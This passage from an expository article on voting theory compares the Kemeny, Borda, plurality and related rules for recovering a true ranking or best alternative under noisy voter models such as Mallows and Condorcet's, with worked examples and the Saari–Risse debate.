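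Rules that ignore most of each ballot can do much worse. Plurality voting, for example, ranks alternatives only by their number of first places. With φ = 1/3 and ten alternatives, only about one ballot in 7,400 puts either of the two worst alternatives first, so the ballots give hardly any evidence about which of them is better. With 20 alternatives, plurality voting needs at least 48 million votes to find the true ranking 75% of the time, while 54 votes are enough for a pairwise-majority consistent rule.

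The Borda rule uses every position on the ballot. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it needs at most on the order of m² · ln(m/ε) votes to recover the correct ranking. This bound grows far more slowly than an exponential, and the rule may need even fewer votes.

Large groups also make the Kemeny ranking easier to compute. When the majority relation is a ranking, one only has to sort the alternatives by it. The difficult cases are those with majority cycles. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves that deciding whether a ranking with a given level of support exists is NP-complete even with three voters, so no known method can solve every such case quickly as the number of alternatives grows.

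All these results assume that people report their judgements honestly. This assumption is reasonable for voters who only want the group to find the truth, but some may want the result to match their own ranking. According to *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), every pairwise-majority consistent rule for four or more alternatives sometimes lets a voter gain by submitting a false ranking. With three alternatives, the Kemeny rule avoids this.

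### When the form of the errors is unknown

For large groups, a much weaker assumption than the constant factor of the Mallows model is enough. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that pairwise-majority consistent rules converge to the true ranking if the probability of a vote depends only on how many pairs it ranks wrongly and falls as that number rises.

One example is the model in which voters repair a cyclic judgement by reversing one comparison at random. The Kemeny rule isn't the maximum likelihood rule for such voters, but it still recovers the correct ranking if there are enough of them. The electorate that converges to a cycle doesn't meet the condition, because its members submit the ranking b, c, a, which has two wrong pairs, more often than a, c, b, which has one.

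The results for pairwise-majority consistent rules still hold if the condition measures distance by the total number of places that alternatives move between two rankings, or by the largest move of any one alternative. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) considers a family of models in which analysts use the votes to estimate the measure of distance. In these models, the ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes again converges to the true one.

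In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah propose choosing the complete ranking that appears on the most ballots. Within a large family that includes most well-known rules, this is the only rule that converges to the true ranking under every noise model in which votes closer to the truth, by some measure of distance, are more probable. Suppose the true ranking is a, b, c, and 40% of voters submit it, while 30% submit b, a, c and 30% submit b, c, a. Because 60% wrongly place b over a, the majority relation and the Kemeny rule converge to b, a, c. The modal ranking rule converges to a, b, c, the most common ballot.

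But this rule is of little use unless the group is enormous or there are few alternatives. With ten alternatives and φ = 2/3, a Mallows voter submits the true ranking about once in 4,200 votes. Among 100 such voters, the chance that at least two submit the same ranking is less than 4%, so there is usually no most common ballot. The rule also depends on the true ranking being the most common one, and a shared mistake can easily prevent that.

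Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, use no noise model. They assume only that the votes are at an average distance of at most t from the true ranking, and they allow the worst possible errors within that limit. Suppose half of the voters submit the true ranking and the other half swap its top two alternatives. If distance is the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order, the average distance is then 0.5. The two rankings fit the votes equally well, so no rule can determine which is true, even with more votes split the same way.

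We can, however, always find a ranking within a distance of 2t of the true one. If we measure distance by the number of pairs on which two rankings disagree, the Kemeny ranking is always this close. It has the smallest possible average distance from the votes, so that average is no greater than the true ranking's, which is at most t. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the Kemeny ranking and the true one is at most the sum of these two averages, and so at most 2t. If voters ranking ten alternatives get five of the 45 pairs wrong on average, the Kemeny ranking gets at most ten wrong, however many voters there are.

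Procaccia and colleagues prove that for many values of t no rule can guarantee substantially better than 2t. The 2t guarantee is weak compared with the near certainty of the large-group theorem, since the group's ranking may be twice as far from the truth as the average vote. But it requires neither independence between voters nor accuracy above 1/2 on every pair. Procaccia and colleagues also used two sets of real votes to test rules designed for the worst case. These rules produced more accurate rankings than many established rules, as long as the assumed value of t was a reasonable overestimate.

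## Finding the best alternative instead of the whole ranking

A committee with one job to fill needs only the best candidate. The probability that a candidate is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings with that candidate on top. So someone who tops two fairly likely rankings can be a better choice than someone who tops only the most likely one.

### Young's example with 60 voters

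Young's example has 60 voters and three alternatives. They rank c above a and c above b, each by 31 to 29, and b above a by 37 to 23. These majorities form the ranking c, b, a, so it is the Kemeny ranking and c is the Condorcet winner.

In Condorcet's model, each disagreeing vote multiplies a ranking's likelihood by the error ratio φ. Take the likelihood of c, b, a as 1. The ranking b, c, a has two more disagreeing votes, so its likelihood is φ². Grouping all six rankings by the alternative at the top gives:

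| Best alternative | Rankings, with agreeing votes out of 180 | Combined likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| c | c, b, a (99) and c, a, b (85) | 1 + φ^14 |
| b | b, c, a (97) and b, a, c (95) | φ² + φ⁴ |
| a | a, c, b (83) and a, b, c (81) | φ^16 + φ^18 |

Both rankings that put b first fit the votes almost as well as the Kemeny ranking. Of the two that put c first, one fits well and the other badly, because it contradicts the large majority for b over a. So b is more likely than c to be best when φ² + φ⁴ is greater than 1 + φ^14. To find where the two sides are equal, write x for φ²:

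x + x² = 1 + x^7.

One solution is x = 1, where p = 1/2 and the votes carry no information. The only other positive solution is x ≈ 0.637, which gives φ ≈ 0.798 and p = 1/(1 + φ) ≈ 0.556. For any p between 1/2 and 0.556, b is the alternative most likely to be best, although c, b, a is still the most likely ranking. If all rankings are equally likely before the vote, the probabilities afterwards are:

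| Accuracy p | a is best | b is best | c is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 15.1% | 46.2% | 38.8% |
| 0.55 | 3.0% | 49.8% | 47.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 39.0% | 60.9% |
| 0.70 | under 0.1% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

### Why Borda's rule appears when voters are barely competent

The Borda scores are 52 for a, 66 for b and 62 for c, so Borda's rule also selects b. The two methods always agree when p is close enough to 1/2, apart from ties.

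If φ = 1 − ε for a small positive ε, a ranking with d extra disagreements has a likelihood of about 1 − dε. The combined likelihoods are about 2 − 6ε for b, 2 − 14ε for c and 2 − 34ε for a. An alternative's combined likelihood therefore depends on the total number of disagreements over all the rankings that put it on top.

Among all the rankings with x on top, half place y over z and half place z over y, so the votes on y and z add the same amount to the total disagreement whichever way they went. Only the votes on pairs that include x affect the total. Every ranking with x on top disagrees with each vote against x, so the total is smallest for the alternative with the fewest votes against it, which is the one with the highest Borda score. Borda's rule also gave the most likely ranking when accuracy rose with distance in a particular way, but here all pairs are equally hard to judge.

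Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, prove this for any number of alternatives. For 60 voters and three alternatives, their proof guarantees the result only when φ is within 2^(−180) of 1. In Young's example, the result holds when φ is within 0.2 of 1.

How close p must be to 1/2 depends on the size of the group. Elkind and Shah point out that if every ballot is repeated k times, the value of φ at which two alternatives are equally likely to be the best becomes its k-th root. With 120 voters who split in the same proportions as Young's 60, b leads only up to p ≈ 0.528, and with 6,000 voters only up to p ≈ 0.5006. So this argument for Borda's rule applies mainly when the votes as a whole are weak evidence, as in a small group of poor judges.

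### Independence assumed about the truth

Young multiplied the probability that c is better than a by the probability that c is better than b, instead of adding up rankings. The majority for c is 31 to 29 in both comparisons, so at p = 0.55 each probability is about 60% and their product is 36%. For b, the probabilities are 40% against c and 94% against a. Their product is 38%, so b comes out ahead, because only one of its comparisons is close while both of c's are.

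However, the multiplication treats "c is better than a" and "c is better than b" as independent facts, and they are dependent if the truth is a ranking. Before anyone votes, the six possible rankings are equally likely, and three of them place c over a. Of the three that place c over b, two also place c over a, so learning that c is better than b raises the probability that c is better than a from 1/2 to 2/3.

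Independence also conflicts with transitivity in the true order of the alternatives, as it did earlier in a single voter's judgements. If the truth about each pair is independent of the others, any of the eight tournaments can be true, and two of them are cycles. The calculation therefore gives a 25% probability, before the vote, that no alternative is best. After the vote at p = 0.55, this probability is still 24%, so the products for a, b and c add up to only 76%.

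With three alternatives, allowing the true pairwise comparisons to form a cycle doesn't affect the choice. If c is better than both a and b, either order of a and b completes a ranking, so the product for c covers exactly the rankings with c on top. The same is true of the products for a and b. Allowing cycles lowers all three probabilities in the same proportion and leaves the threshold at 0.556.

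With four alternatives, one can be better than the other three while those three form a cycle. The product then counts possibilities that are not rankings, and these can fit the votes better for some alternatives than for others.

### Four alternatives and a truth that may be cyclic

Elkind and Shah noticed that Young had in effect used a model with a possibly cyclic truth, although he meant to study rankings. They also defend that model in its own right. If people compare alternatives by several criteria at once, there may be no order of quality, only a correct answer for each pair. The best alternative is then one that is truly better than every other, if there is one. After the vote, the probability that x is best is the product, over all other alternatives y, of

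1 / (1 + φ^(votes for x over y − votes for y over x)).

Before the vote, the probability that some alternative is best is m/2^(m−1). This is 75% for three alternatives, 50% for four and about 2% for ten. The model is therefore hard to reconcile with the belief that one of ten candidates must be the best.

Elkind and Shah use three voters to show that the two models can disagree. The voters rank the alternatives a, b, c, d; d, a, b, c; and c, d, b, a. In pairwise votes, a beats b and c, b beats c, d beats a and b, and c beats d, each by 2 to 1.

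For each possible best alternative, we can count the disagreeing votes under every order of the other three:

| Disagreeing votes out of 18 | a best, others ranked | a best, others in a cycle | d best, others ranked | d best, others in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only rankings count as possible truths, d is more likely to be best than a. Its combined likelihood exceeds a's by φ^7 (1 − φ)² (1 + φ), which is positive for every φ below 1. At p = 0.6, d is only 1.06 times as likely as a, but at p = 0.9 it is 3.4 times as likely. If cyclic truths count too, a and d are tied at every p. The tie arises mainly because a could be best while b is better than c, c better than d, and d better than b. That possibility fits the votes as well as the best-fitting ranking does, but no order of quality can produce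 it.

If the true pairwise comparisons must form a ranking, d is the most likely winner both as p approaches 1 and as p approaches 1/2. If they may form a cycle, a and d tie in both limits. Elkind and Shah also give eight rankings for which each model has a single winner, but the winners differ.

A practical reason to use the cyclic model anyway is that it needs only m − 1 factors for each alternative. The model with a true ranking needs a sum over (m − 1)! rankings for each, and Procaccia and his co-authors proved that the general problem is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard as p approaches 1. As p approaches 1/2, a single Borda winner is the answer in both models, but Elkind and Shah conjecture that the problem with a true ranking is hard when several alternatives share the highest Borda score.

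As p approaches 1, the cyclic model selects a winner of Nicolaus Tideman's rule, which adds up the margins of each alternative's defeats and elects the alternative with the smallest total. If the majorities form a cycle, any ranking must override some of them. The Kemeny rule chooses a ranking that minimises the combined margin of the overridden majorities. Elkind and Shah prove that some ranking with Tideman's winner on top overrides majorities whose combined margin is at most twice that minimum.

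Young's multiplication is wrong in principle with four or more alternatives, but their simulations suggest that it seldom changes the winner in small groups. They drew 5,000 sets of Mallows votes for each of several noise levels, with five or seven voters and five or seven alternatives. They then compared the two models' sets of winners on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average difference stayed below 0.15 for the rules that assume very accurate voters and below 0.03 for the rules that assume very inaccurate ones.

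### When voters are very accurate

Young concluded that when p is close to 1, the best choice is the alternative that does best in its weakest comparison. This is true for three alternatives but can fail for more. The 15-voter example that showed why successive deletion fails is also a counterexample here. The fewest votes a gets in any comparison is six, against each of c and d. By contrast, b gets only five against a, and c and d each get only four against b. Young's criterion therefore selects a, but the most likely ranking is b, c, d, a.

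Procaccia and colleagues show that when p is close enough to 1, the alternative most likely to be best is at the top of a Kemeny ranking. Any ranking that is not a Kemeny ranking has at least one more disagreement with the votes, so its likelihood is at most φ times that of a Kemeny ranking. Each alternative heads (m − 1)! rankings. If φ is below 1/(m − 1)!, the rankings headed by an alternative that tops no Kemeny ranking therefore have a smaller total likelihood than a single Kemeny ranking. This condition holds for p above 2/3 with three alternatives and above 6/7 with four, however many people vote. For the 15 voters, b is therefore the right choice whenever p is above 6/7. It also has the highest Borda score, so it is the right choice when p is near 1/2 as well.

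Elkind and Shah describe this work as a correction of Young's analysis. The correction keeps his result for Borda's rule but replaces the weakest comparison with the Kemeny ranking.

### Choosing a shortlist

Procaccia and his co-authors became interested in the problem through EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. Players propose thousands of designs a week, but a laboratory can make only a few. The organisers need a shortlist with at least one excellent design, which the laboratory will then identify. The best shortlist of k alternatives is the k that are individually most likely to be best. When p is close to 1/2, these have the k highest Borda scores.

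To name the top k alternatives in the correct order when p is close to 1/2, one scores each possible ordered list of k alternatives. The score is the sum of their Borda scores minus the number of votes among them that contradict the list's order, and the list with the highest score is chosen. This is Borda's rule when k = 1 and the Kemeny rule when k = m, with intermediate values of k giving rules between the two.

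In Young's example, listing c and then b scores 62 + 66 − 29 = 99, while listing b and then c scores 66 + 62 − 31 = 97. At p = 0.52, a committee should therefore answer "b" if asked for the best alternative, but "c, then b" if asked for the top two in order. These answers are consistent because naming only b is also right if the true ranking is b, a, c, whereas naming c and then b is right only if the true ranking is c, b, a.

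In simulations with ten voters, ten alternatives and p = 0.55, Borda's rule found the best alternative almost exactly as often as the optimal method and much more often than the Kemeny rule or plurality voting. At p = 0.6 its lead was smaller. These simulations used Mallows votes, so they don't show that Borda's rule would do as well if voters made other kinds of errors.

### Plurality voting, without any pairs

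All these methods start from pairwise comparisons, which List and Goodin avoid. They observe in a footnote that Young seems to treat a voter's pairwise choices as independent, even though those choices constrain one another. In their own theorem, each voter names only a favourite. A single choice can't form a cycle, so the theorem needs no assumption about how a voter's judgements on different pairs are related.

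The premise is that voters choose independently of each other, each with the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_k of naming the k options, and that the correct option has a higher probability than any other single option. Two conclusions follow:

- the correct option is more likely than any other to win the most votes;
- the probability that it wins tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

The proof of the first conclusion pairs each result in which a wrong option j wins with the result in which j and the correct option i exchange vote totals. If i has n_i votes and j has n_j after the exchange, the new result is more probable than the old one by a factor of (p_i/p_j)^(n_i − n_j), which is above 1. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, as in the theorem for two options.

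A voter can be wrong most of the time and still satisfy the premise. The correct option doesn't have to beat all its rivals together, only each of them separately. List and Goodin give these probabilities that the correct option wins outright:

| Probabilities of naming each option, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.489 |
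| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.965 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | nearly 1 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | nearly 1 |

The first row shows how slow convergence can be. Even with 1,001 voters, the correct option has less than a 50% chance of winning outright, although it is still more likely to win than either of the others.

The premise also depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose a is correct and voters name a, b and c with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If a fourth option, almost as good as a, takes half of a's votes, a large group will elect b. List and Goodin take the options as given and leave aside strategic voting, which they suspect could be a greater risk with many options.

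A large group can meet this premise and still fail under pairwise voting, or the other way round. Let a be the best alternative again:

| Shares of the votes | Most first places | Pairwise majorities |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c 40%; b, c, a 30%; c, b, a 30% | a | a loses to both |
| a, b, c 30%; b, a, c 36%; c, a, b 34% | b | a beats both |

To compare plurality voting with rules that need rankings, List and Goodin had to turn probabilities for first choices into probabilities for rankings. Their method amounts to the Plackett–Luce model, with the first-choice probabilities as strengths. For 51 voters and three options, each rule selects the correct option with these probabilities:

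| Rule | First choices 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | First choices 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.666 | 0.972 |
| Pairwise majority (Condorcet winner) | 0.740 | 0.991 |
| Borda | 0.760 | 0.994 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.737 | 0.989 |
| Coombs | 0.775 | 0.993 |

The Coombs rule repeatedly eliminates the option that most voters rank last. List and Goodin count ties and majority cycles as failures. They conclude that groups of this size or larger can choose among these rules on other grounds, such as simplicity or fairness, with little loss of accuracy. That is true in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column plurality and Coombs differ by 0.11, which is not negligible.

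Plurality voting is much better at finding the best alternative than at finding a whole ranking. In the earlier example with 20 alternatives, it needed millions of Mallows votes to find the ranking. But each of those voters puts the best alternative first with probability 2/3, so 54 votes are enough to elect it with probability above 99%.

### Does this favour Borda or Condorcet?

According to List and Goodin, Condorcet discovered that the best choice depends on p, and that Borda's rule gives that choice when p is near 1/2. He then dropped the probability calculations and turned to pairwise majorities. Some commentators suspect he did not want to support Borda, his great adversary in the Academy of Sciences.

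Procaccia and his co-authors argue that noisy votes are the case that matters, because with accurate voters any reasonable method soon finds the truth. This is a good argument for Borda's rule in a small group of weak judges who want a single winner. For a whole ranking, Condorcet's model supports the Kemeny rule at every p above 1/2.

Many people will also find Borda's choice in Young's example hard to accept. The vote totals could come from 31 voters with the ranking cba, 23 with abc and six with bac. More than half of the voters would then rank c first, and only six would rank b first. At p = 0.55, b is still the most likely to be best under Condorcet's model, because the other 29 voters all put c last and the model treats every comparison on a ballot as equally good evidence. If voters were better at recognising the best alternative than at ordering the rest, their first choices would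 deserve more weight.

The mathematician Donald Saari is the best-known modern defender of Borda's rule. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) reports a recent swing towards the rule and cites Saari's result that, of all the rules that give points for each position, only Borda's always ranks a Condorcet winner above an alternative that loses to every other. This result compares Borda's rule only with other points systems. In Young's example, Borda's rule ranks c, the Condorcet winner, above a, which loses to both others, but it elects b, whereas the Kemeny rule always puts a Condorcet winner first.

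Saari's main argument is that removing the three ballots from Condorcet's paradox (a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b) should not affect the result, because together they put each alternative once in each position and so ought to cancel out. Removing them never changes the order of the Borda scores, since each alternative loses three points, but it can change the Kemeny ranking. Risse, in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, replies that these ballots cancel only for someone who already thinks that voting should measure the standing of each alternative. They don't cancel for someone who wants the ranking with the most pairwise support, because they favour one alternative in every pair.

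By themselves, such ballots give no reason to think that any one alternative is more likely to be best than another. But they favour the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b over the other three, and combined with other votes this can change which alternative is most likely to be best. With Young's 60 voters and p = 0.6, c is 1.56 times as likely as b to be best. Adding three such sets of ballots, nine voters in all, makes b 1.68 times as likely as c. In Condorcet's model, a rule that always cancels these ballots discards evidence, so Saari's requirement needs some justification other than finding the truth.

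Saari's objection that the Kemeny rule treats some consistent voters as cyclic applies to these three. Risse answers that the objection can't favour Borda's rule, because that rule requires rankings and so doesn't apply to cyclic voters. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, points out that the rule does apply, because a Borda score is a sum of pairwise votes. A cyclic vote on three alternatives gives each one point and so doesn't affect the result. Saari is right, but this also means that Borda's rule can't use pairwise totals to distinguish consistent voters from cyclic ones either.

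Risse concludes that neither side can refute the other. Borda's rule measures the support for each alternative and the Kemeny rule measures the support for each ranking, and he considers both reasonable. Saari doubts that "reasonable" means much in this argument. For voters trying to find the truth, the disagreement is narrower, because anyone who knows p can calculate the probability that each alternative is best.

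When p is unknown, Elkind and Shah propose returning every alternative that is most likely to be best for some value of p. For Young's 60 voters, this method returns both b and c. In their simulations, it returned a single alternative more than 80% of the time, so the value of p usually made no difference to the choice.
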